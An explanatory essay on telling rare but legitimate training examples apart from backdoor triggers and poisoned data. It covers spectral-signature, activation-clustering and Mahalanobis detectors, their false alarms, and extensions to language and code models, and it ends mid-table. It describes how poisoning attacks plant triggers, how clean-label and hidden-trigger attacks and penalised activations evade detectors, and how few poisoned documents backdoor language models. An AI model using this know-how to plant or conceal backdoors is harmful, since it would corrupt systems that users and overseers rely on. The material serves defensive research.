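# Telling legitimately rare inputs apart from backdoor triggers and poisoned data

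## Poisoned data, triggers and the search for unusual examples

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes what a machine-learning model learns by adding or altering some of its training examples. Many defences search for examples that the model represents or learns differently from the rest. Rare but legitimate examples can stand out in the same way, and the defence then discards them along with the poisoned ones.

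Suppose a company collects 10,000 photographs of road signs to train a program that sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Nearly all come from the United States, where stop signs are red octagons. In 100 of them, the stop sign has a yellow sticker at the bottom, and somebody has labelled these photographs "speed limit". Another 100 come from Japan, where stop signs are red triangles that point down, and these are correctly labelled "stop". Both batches are small and look odd beside the other photographs with the same label. The company would like to delete the stickered photographs and keep the Japanese ones, but it does not know that either batch exists.

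### Training and representations

The program is a classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Each training example pairs a photograph with a label, the class that a person or an automatic process has given it. The photograph enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output aᵢ₋₁ by a table of weights wᵢ, adds constants bᵢ and applies a simple non-linear function φ to produce its activations, aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The last layer produces a probability for each class, and the network outputs the most probable one.

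Training adjusts the network's weights and constants to make the total loss small, where the loss on an example is large if the network gives its label a low probability. Every example counts toward that total in the same way, whether its label is correct or false. With the usual loss functions, the examples on which a model does badly also affect the weights most, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. A small group of unusual examples can therefore have more influence than its size suggests, whether it consists of the Japanese signs or the stickered ones.

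An input's representation is the set of activations it produces in the network, usually in a late layer. Two photographs that the network treats alike tend to have similar representations even if their pixels have little in common. Many detectors use representations to give each example an outlier score, which is how far it lies from most of the data by some measure.

### Poisoning and backdoors

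Few developers gather all their training data themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how dataset creators take material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can put corrupted files online and wait for a bot to collect them. Some attackers want to ruin a model's overall accuracy, which its owner will usually notice from ordinary tests. Others want a mistake on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attacker wants a model that works normally until an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as the sticker in the road-sign example. The model then produces the output the attacker chose.

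In an early experiment, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) copied some training images of handwritten digits, lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed the copies' labels and retrained the network. When they used a single pixel to make the network read one chosen digit as another, its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and it failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of marked digits.

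They then took a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs that they labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. That average alone would have given an owner little reason to worry, although the bomb version lost 12 points on genuine speed-limit signs. A real Post-it note on a stop sign near the researchers' office also caused the sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign.

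Gu and colleagues also examined one of the traffic-sign networks and found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. This is a good reason to look for backdoors in a model's activations, at least for simple attacks like this one.

In *BadNets*, the attacker ran the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model, had no access to the other training data, and could only add a few examples. About 50 poisoned photographs in a face-recognition set of roughly 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. The researchers also built physical versions of the attack, in which the trigger was a pair of reading glasses.

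The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. Turner and colleagues write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where T adds the trigger to an input x, f is the trained model, y is the true label and t is the attacker's target. The condition y ≠ t excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because they would count as successes even without a backdoor.

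Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors learned from poisoned text by three models, of up to 4 billion parameters, survived clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning as command-line agents.

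### Wrong labels and right ones

The stickered stop signs are an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label. In a clean-label attack, the label stays correct. In the notation of *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, a dirty-label attacker turns a clean pair (x, y) into (x̂, ŷ), and a clean-label attacker turns it into (x̂, y).

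Dirty-label attacks are vulnerable to detection because their poisoned examples have the wrong labels. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones and about 280 that were not poisoned. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average. A person could see at a glance that some of the 20 were mislabeled.

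Turner and colleagues tried a simple clean-label attack, adding the trigger to images that already belonged to the target class. It failed, with only one class passing 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. A network can recognise a correctly labelled bird from its ordinary features, so it learns little about the trigger. They therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending them slightly towards another class with a generative model or by adding small changes that raise another network's loss. A person still sees a bird, but the ordinary features are now unreliable for the network, and the trigger is the easiest thing to learn. The resulting poisoned examples are correctly labelled and hard to learn, as are many genuine photographs of unusual things.

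Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST. However, the attack in *Narcissus* (2022) needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set. Clean-label attacks are also harder to detect, and most training-time defences are largely ineffective against them, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines the reverse threat, in which an attacker changes labels and leaves every image untouched. Inspecting the images alone would not reveal such an attack.

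### Where a detector acts

One defense against poisoning is training-time filtering, which removes suspicious examples from the training set before or during training. Vassilev and colleagues write that such methods rely on poisoned examples typically being different from examples that no attacker controls. One early method adds each example to the training set in turn and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. A more recent method, EPIc, repeatedly drops examples during training if their gradients, the directions in which they push the model's weights, are far from those of other examples.

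Run-time flagging, used by the detector STRIP, checks each input that reaches the finished model rather than the training set. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) notes that users who download a model or pay another company to train it never control the training data. For them, run-time flagging may be the only option besides inspecting the model itself. A run-time detector also has less information than one that checks training data, because it has no label to compare with the image and must often decide about one input at a time.

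If a training-data filter wrongly deletes the Japanese stop signs, the model never learns to recognize them and will probably misclassify them for as long as it is in use. If a run-time detector wrongly flags one, the user gets a refusal or a delay, even though the model might have classified the sign correctly.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose the company runs a filter over its 10,000 photographs and the filter flags 300 of them, as follows (the numbers are invented).

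| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (stickered stop signs) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean, Japanese stop signs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Clean, all other photographs | 140 | 9,660 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 90 flagged poisoned photographs are true positives, and the 210 flagged clean ones are false positives. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 210 out of 9,900, or 2.1%. This rate can differ greatly between groups. The filter flags 70% of the Japanese signs and 1.4% of the other clean photographs. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 90 out of 300, or 30%. It depends on how common poison is as well as on the quality of the filter.

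All these figures change with the threshold, the outlier score above which the filter flags an example. A lower threshold flags more poisoned examples, but also more clean photographs. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn poisoned example scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one (with ties counting as half). A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

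A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail completely on a small group. Suppose every Japanese sign scored higher than every poisoned photograph, and every other clean photograph scored lower. The AUROC would be 9,800/9,900, or about 0.99, but any threshold that caught even one poisoned photograph would also flag all 100 Japanese signs.

### Rare, out of distribution, mislabelled, malicious

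The Japanese signs are rare-but-valid examples, meaning that they are genuine and correctly labelled but of a kind that is scarce in the data. When such examples share a class and some other attribute, researchers call them a minority group. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a minority group as one with far fewer examples than the average group in the dataset. It need not be a social minority. The paper uses two standard benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and its smallest group is water birds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training images of faces, and when the task is to recognise blond hair, its smallest group is blond men.

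People often confuse being rare with being out-of-distribution, mislabelled or malicious. An example is rare if the dataset contains few like it, so the red triangle would be ordinary in a Japanese collection. Vassilev and colleagues define an out-of-distribution example as one that comes from a different time, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment, than the training data. A rare example need not be out-of-distribution. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, similarly separates out-of-distribution examples from hard ones, which belong to the training distribution but typically sit in its thinly populated tail. A mislabelled example has a label that does not match its content, for whatever reason. A malicious example is one that somebody created or altered to make the model misbehave.

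None of the four properties implies another. These are the combinations that cause most of the trouble:

| Example | Rare | Out of distribution | Mislabelled | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese stop sign in the training set, labelled "stop" | yes | no | no | no |
| The same sign, labelled "warning" by a confused annotator | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ordinary photograph with an accidental wrong label | no | no | yes | no |
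| Stickered stop sign that an attacker labelled "speed limit" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ordinary photograph whose label an attacker changed | no | no | yes | yes |
| Clean-label poison with a trigger | yes | no | no | yes |
| Swedish sign in front of a US-trained model now used in Sweden | no | yes | no label | no |
| Stickered stop sign in front of the backdoored model | yes | no | no label | yes |

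The poisoned training examples are marked "no" under "out of distribution" by definition, because they are part of the data that trained the model. Some defences rely on a looser idea, that poison comes from a different distribution than the clean examples, and they need a set of trusted clean examples for comparison. The stickered sign at run time is also marked "no" because the training data included the sticker, which is why the backdoor works.

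Rarity and malice tend to go together. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, or the backdoor would often go off by accident and make users suspicious. A search for rare features therefore has a fair chance of finding triggers. But of the properties compared here, the confused annotator's Japanese sign and the attacker's stickered sign differ only in the person's intention, which can't be seen in the photograph.

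A single statistic may fail to separate a bad example from a difficult one, even when there is no attacker. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are, over the course of training. Entropy falls steadily for correctly labelled images as a whole and stays high for mislabelled ones. But the paper also shows almost identical entropy curves for two medical images of harmless moles, one wrongly labelled as melanoma and the other correctly labelled but hard to learn.

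## How activation-based detectors score an example

A defender can inspect how the network represents the photographs instead of inspecting the photographs themselves. Detectors that do this rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples occupy different regions of the representation space. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and Mahalanobis distance are common ways of looking for the poisoned region. All of them start from a list of vectors, one per example, that contains no record of who made each example or why.

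### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that cleans a training set without any trusted examples. The defender only has to choose ε, an upper limit on the share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned. The procedure is:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and compute the representation R(xᵢ) of each.
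3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̄, from each one. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find v, the top right singular vector of M, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a share of 1.5ε.
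7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

In the road-sign example, most photographs labelled "speed limit" produce similar activations, but those of the stickered stop signs differ in a consistent way. If the difference is large enough, v points from the ordinary signs towards the stickered ones, which then get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues expect a large difference because a trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies the network's response to it. The same calculation on raw pixels did not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

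The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to one class. The filter removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main results, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned data. These were strong results in 2018, against simple triggers on images with the wrong labels.

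### The separation condition

Tran and colleagues also prove when the method should work. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W. Poisoned examples make up a share ε of the class, and neither distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction. The two groups are separable along v if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Clean and poisoned examples are separable if, for some cut-off distance from the class average, measured along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie within it. If ε is 5%, this is guaranteed when the squared distance between the means is at least 120σ², which puts the means about 11σ apart. If ε is 1%, the guarantee requires about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper does not derive the smallest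 possible constant, so the filter may also catch poison that lies closer.

The reason lies in the covariance matrix of the mixed class, which records how much the representations vary in every direction. Its top eigenvector is v. Write Δ for μ_D − μ_W. The average of the whole class is (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W, so the clean group's centre lies εΔ away from it, and the poisoned group's centre lies (1 − ε)Δ away on the other side. Measured around the shared average, each group's covariance is its own covariance plus a term for this offset:

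- clean: Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ
- poisoned: Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ

Here ΔΔᵀ is a matrix that adds variance only along the line between the two centres. Weighting the groups by their sizes gives the covariance of the whole class:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Together, the first two terms add at most σ² of variance in any direction. The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the centres, which comes to 5.7σ² when ε is 5% and the centres are as close as the condition allows. That line is therefore at or near the direction of greatest variance, so v must point roughly along it.

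The formula uses only the size of the smaller group, its distance from the rest and the spread of both groups, so W could just as well be the distribution of the legitimate Japanese stop signs. Suppose the company has 2,000 photographs labelled "stop" and 2,000 labelled "speed limit", so that the Japanese signs and the stickered signs each make up 5% of their class. If both batches lie 11σ from the other photographs in their class, both meet the condition. With ε set to 5%, the filter deletes 150 photographs from each class, probably including nearly all the stickered signs in one and nearly all the Japanese signs in the other.

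Whether a genuine minority lies that far out depends on what the network has learned. Tran and colleagues tested the filter on a class with natural subgroups by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding photographs of cars with a trigger. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, which is good evidence that variety within a class doesn't necessarily hide the poison. But cats and dogs each made up half of the clean images, so neither was a small group far from the average. A few hundred cats in a class of dogs would have been a closer match to the Japanese signs.

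### A deletion quota for every class

The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the filter deletes the same share from all of them. Suppose there are ten classes of 5,000 images, and one class contains 250 poisoned images. With ε at 5%, the filter deletes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total. Even if it finds all the poison, it deletes 3,500 clean images, so its precision is at most 6.7% and its false-positive rate is at least about 7%.

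Nine of those classes contain no poison, and in them v is the direction in which the clean images vary most. The filter deletes the images farthest out in that direction, on either side. If a class has a distinctive minority, v might point toward it.

The quota also forces the filter to delete examples when it cannot detect the poison. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images that have the correct label and no visible trigger. They slightly changed the pixels of an image from the target class until its representation resembled that of an image from another class with the trigger pasted on. None of the training images contained the trigger, but a network trained on them had an average accuracy of only 44% on images with the trigger, against 99% for a clean network.

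The spectral filter was tested on ten pairs of classes, with the poisoned class identified in advance to help it. In each pair, that class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter flagged 135 images. In eight pairs, none of the flagged images was poisoned. In the other two, 55 and 8 were. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs.

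### Activation clustering

A backdoored network can give a poisoned example and a clean one the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign as a speed limit because of the sign's own features, but it gives a stickered stop sign that label because of stop-sign features together with the sticker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) looks for this difference in the last hidden layer.

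The method trains a network on the untrusted data, records each example's activations and groups them by label. It then compresses each activation vector to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in very many dimensions. It divides each class into two clusters with k-means, which chooses two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one and moves each centre to the average of its examples. The last two steps repeat until the clusters stop changing.

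With k set to 2, k-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains any poison. The defender therefore needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues propose three.

The simplest score is a cluster's relative size. If the defender believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a share p of a class, any cluster containing less than that share is suspect. In the experiments, clean classes often split close to half and half, and the most uneven split was 70/30. But if k-means puts the Japanese signs in their own cluster, it contains 5% of the class and the rule flags it.

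Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the others in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b). It is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 when there is no real division. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison. In the experiments, clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated clean from poisoned classes perfectly. A compact group of Japanese signs would raise the score just as a compact group of stickered signs would.

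Chen and colleagues prefer the remaining rule, exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster. Let l be the number of examples that get their training label, and p the number that get the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned. The new network has not learned the backdoor, so it should classify most of the stickered signs as stop signs, which also reveals their source class. In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

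This rule has the best chance of correctly keeping the Japanese signs, because it compares their labels with what the rest of the data implies. They pass if the new network has learned enough from the American signs to recognise them. However, a network trained without any red triangles labelled "stop" might well classify most of them as warning signs. The ratio would then fall below 1, and the whole group would be flagged as mislabelled warning signs. The clean clusters in the experiments contained between 30% and 70% of their class, so the network still had plenty of similar examples to learn from after the exclusion. A cluster that holds nearly all the examples of some rare kind is harder to judge, because excluding it leaves few similar examples for training.

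In the original tests, clustering activations was 99.97% accurate on handwritten digits with 10% poison, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering activations also made no mistakes on road signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end.

Chen and colleagues also tested classes made of several natural subgroups. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned a class of warning signs that included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in every such test. They suggest that the network had to learn to tell a 7 from a 4, but not from an 8 that shared its label.

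By that explanation, genuine subgroups, including rare ones, have some protection from being flagged. The result for warning signs is especially encouraging, since the method flagged no clean sign in a very mixed class. But 30% of that class was poisoned, which gave k-means a large and distinct group to find. In a class without poison, k-means still has to divide the examples, and the best division available may be one that separates a natural subgroup from the rest.

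### Both detectors on medical images

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the two 2018 methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The attack was dirty-label, and its trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. The clustering detector flagged the smaller cluster in a class only if it held at most 35% of the class. Tamang trained five networks in each setting, each with a different random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training.

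The poisoning rates in the study are shares of the whole dataset. Because all the poison goes into one class, its share of that class is much higher:

| Dataset | Poison in the whole dataset | Poison in the target class | Spectral AUROC | Share of poison that clustering caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
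| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both detectors failed in the last setting, although the backdoor worked on 97% of attacked images. Clustering probably failed because of its 35% limit. Half of the target class was poisoned, so a correct split would have produced two equal clusters, both too large to flag.

Tamang does not explain the failure of spectral signatures, but the covariance calculation suggests a reason, which is that the method needs the poisoned examples to be a minority of the class. When ε is one half, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned centres, so squared distance from the average does not separate the two groups.

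Part of the earlier decline in AUROC comes instead from ranking scores within each class. Tamang replaces each spectral score with its within-class rank, so the most extreme image in a clean class ranks as high as the most extreme poisoned image. Even if the detector separated the poison perfectly within the target class, its AUROC in the last setting would be only about 0.78. The deletion quota has the same problem, since every class has a top 10% whether or not anyone has attacked it.

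In the runs without any poison, every flagged image is a false alarm. On the 4,708 X-rays, clustering flagged nothing with any of the five seeds. On the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged nothing with three seeds, but 1,731 images (3.46%) with a fourth and 1,499 (3.00%) with the fifth. Tamang suggests that some of the networks may have formed internal groupings unrelated to poison, for example around near-duplicate images or visual subclasses, but has not established the cause. Because the same clean image can be flagged in one training run and not in another, a hospital or company that trained only one network would not know whether that network was prone to false alarms.

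### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation x lies from a collection of others, taking account of how much that collection normally varies:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the collection's mean and Σ its covariance matrix. With a single activation, this is simply the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ reduces differences in directions where the collection varies a lot and magnifies differences in directions where it hardly varies. A detector can use d(x) as its outlier score. Unlike the other two methods, this one can score a single new input, so it also works at run time.

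If the representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance equals −2 log p(x) plus a constant, where p(x) is the probability density at x. Under this assumption, a high score means a low density, so the detector literally measures rarity. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses this relation to study anomalies in language models.

Li and colleagues found that ordinary rare words get high scores. They fitted the distribution to 1,000 unpoisoned sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of British writing and speech, and scored the words in 5,000 more. Common words lay near the centre and rare words at the edge. This relationship was strong in the lower layers of all three models tested and weakened in the upper layers, disappearing in one model. A defender can therefore avoid some false alarms by scoring activations from the upper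 layers, but some rare words still get high scores there.

How high a group scores depends on how many members it has in the collection. As an illustration, take one activation with a standard deviation of 1 among the majority. A second group has the same spread, but its centre lies 6 standard deviations away. It makes up a share p of the data, and the defender, unaware that there are two groups, calculates a single mean and variance for everything. The mean moves towards the second group by 6p, and the pooled variance is 1 + 36p(1 − p). The group's centre therefore scores

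6(1 − p) / √(1 + 36p(1 − p)).

The group's centre scores about 4.5 if the group is 2% of the data, but 1.85 if it is 20%. With a threshold of 3 and normally distributed activations, the detector flags nearly all of the group at 2% and almost none of it at 20%. The group's members produce the same activations in both cases, so the difference in scores comes only from the group's size.

Moving the group farther from the rest of the data does not raise its score much, because distance also increases the pooled variance. The score of the group's centre cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p), where p is the group's share of the data. This limit is 7 for a group that makes up 2% of the data and 2 for one that makes up 20%. An attacker who can add enough poison therefore shifts the standard of comparison towards the poisoned examples, making them harder to flag. A legitimate minority also becomes harder to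 flag as its share of the data grows.

Spectral signatures can respond to group size in the opposite way. At 20%, the group in this example adds 5.8 to the variance along its own direction, so v is likely to point at it. The group also meets the separation condition, which requires a distance of about 5.5 standard deviations at that size. At 2%, the group adds only 0.7, and the condition would require a distance of about 17 standard deviations. The class may well vary more in some other direction, and v would then miss the group. A rare-but-valid group can therefore escape one detector and be flagged by the other, so combining the two does not necessarily make it less likely to be flagged.

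Some defenders calculate μ and Σ from a reference set of trusted clean examples instead of the pooled data. This prevents poison from shifting these estimates, but they also don't account for any genuine group missing from the reference set. If such a group is 6 standard deviations from the mean, it scores 6, the same as a poisoned group at that distance.

### Use in language models

Recent defences for language models build on these scores. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a spectral score. It calculates the distance in the three layers that best separate the task's classes, using a small clean reference set. The spectral score measures how far a single direction dominates the changes in an input's representation from each layer to the next. The threshold is set to reject 5% of clean inputs.

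The researchers tested the detector on text classifiers built from BERT, BART and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen. Its average AUROC was 0.98, and it rejected about 6% of clean inputs. On a BERT sentiment classifier, it caught every input whose trigger was a fixed sentence about a 3D film, but missed 32% of those whose trigger was a biblical writing style. Some people do write in a biblical style, so that trigger is closer to a rare but valid feature than an odd fixed sentence is.

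*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies a simpler form of the distance to generative models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its monitor takes the change in activations between neighbouring layers, divides each component by its usual standard deviation and combines the results across all layers. It learns what is usual from 200 clean examples. If a prompt scores too high, the system returns a fixed safe reply before the model produces any text.

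Attack success fell to an average of 0.9% on one model and 0.7% on another. On the other two it fell to 4.2% and 1.3%, after the researchers excluded one backdoored version of each that produced the attacker's kind of output even without a trigger. The monitor also blocked between 12% and 16% of clean inputs, somewhat more than the 10% its threshold was meant to allow. The reference sample is small enough that it can miss unusual users. If a group sends 1% of all requests, a random sample of 200 will contain two of its requests on average and has a 13% chance of containing none.

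*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that attackers can violate latent separability, for example by penalising differences between clean and triggered activations while training the backdoor. In the paper's tests, Mahalanobis detectors achieved an AUROC above 0.94 on a simple language-model backdoor once the model had learned it well, but were close to random on a harder one.

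### Use in code models

Source code varies more than small photographs do, and poison may not show up along a single direction. Researchers who adapted spectral signatures to code therefore score each example on several top singular vectors, usually ten. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared this usual setting with 27 others on models that write short summaries of Python functions. Another setting worked better in six of nine attack scenarios. In one of those six, the usual setting left attack success at 100%, while the best setting reduced it to 4.3%.

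No number of vectors was best at every poisoning rate. When 1% of the data was poisoned, ten or more vectors worked far better than three or fewer, but at 5% and 10%, fewer vectors worked slightly better. A real defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so they can't use it to choose the number of vectors. Using more vectors also gives unusual clean code more directions in which to score highly. In every setting, the filter deleted a fixed 10% or 15% of the data. If 1% is poisoned and the filter deletes 15%, at least 14 of every 15 deleted examples are clean.

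Le and colleagues examined some of the filter's mistakes and suggest that clean code can score higher because it is long or complex. The evidence is tentative because the patterns differed between the two models they compared. They define the false-positive rate as the share of flagged examples that are clean, or one minus precision, so it is not comparable with the rates that most other papers report.

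Poisoned data without a trigger is even harder to detect. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure programs in a training set with insecure ones that do the same job and left the task descriptions unchanged. The poisoned examples had no rare word or odd line of code for a network to represent differently.

Spectral signatures flagged about 10% of the examples in the clean version of this dataset. Activation clustering was much less predictable, with accuracy on clean data ranging from 0.99 down to 0.39 depending on the model and the clustering method. At 0.39, it flagged 61% of the clean examples. When Improta poisoned 20% of the data, spectral signatures found a quarter of the poison in the best case, and half of the examples they flagged were clean. With the weakest of the three models, they found only 2% of the poison, less than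 deleting the same number of examples at random would have removed.

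## Is a trigger different in kind from a rare feature?

Outlier scores can mistake a rare but genuine group of examples for poison because both can lie far from the rest of the data. A better score would help only if planted examples differ from natural ones in a way detectable from the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that in general no such difference exists.

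### Triggers as features

The argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger is a feature. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, written as a function φ that equals 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it doesn't. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a yellow sticker at the bottom".
2. Natural data contain features of every degree of rarity and strength. Some appear in only a few examples and still have a large effect on what the model predicts.
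3. A rare and influential feature could therefore be natural or planted. Unless the defender assumes something about natural data or about the attack, nothing in the dataset shows which it is.

If this is right, every defence that works must rely on such an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Khaddaj and colleagues contrast backdoor defence with robust statistics, the field that inspired many outlier detectors. In that field, an adversary chooses a small share of the data and the rest comes from a distribution with a known structure, such as a nearly normal one. The guarantees depend on that structure, and nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

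The conclusion is almost trivially true in one sense. A filter is a calculation on a dataset, so if an attacker and an innocent contributor upload the same files, the filter gives the same result for both. How often their files would look alike is a separate question, and a defender can think about it in terms of odds:

odds of an attack, given the group = prior odds of an attack × P(group | attack) / P(group | no attack).

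A hundred stop signs labelled "speed limit", all with the same sticker in the same place, would hardly ever turn up without an attack, so they are strong evidence of one. A hundred red triangles labelled "stop" are weak evidence, because stop signs in Japan are red triangles and a Japanese contributor would upload them. Both judgements depend on how likely the images are with and without an attack. Estimating those probabilities takes knowledge of road signs and attackers, and an outlier score doesn't provide either one.

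*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related formal result. In its setup, a detector must decide whether a training set of N examples is clean or partly drawn from a backdoor distribution P_b. The detector is given the whole training set and the exact clean distribution P₀, which is more than any real defender has. The only information it is given about P_b is that the total variation distance between P_b and P₀ is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

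If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above 0, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that with β at 0.001 and an allowed error rate of 10%, a detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images the size of those in CIFAR-10.

This worst-case theorem rules out a detector that works for any data and any attack, but it doesn't show that any particular attack on real photographs is undetectable. If the defender also knows P_b, the problem becomes an ordinary statistical test between two known distributions. The theorem also doesn't apply if clean and poisoned examples never overlap.

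### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

To illustrate their argument, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted generated images of hats onto photographs of cats from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these photographs is more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when somebody adds a hat to it.

The other two examples require no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to a non-deer image makes the label "deer" more likely.

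A defender might hope to recognise malice by any of five marks:

| Possible mark | Hats pasted on cats | Tennis ball | Deer antlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in the training set | yes | no, it has its own class | no, common among deer |
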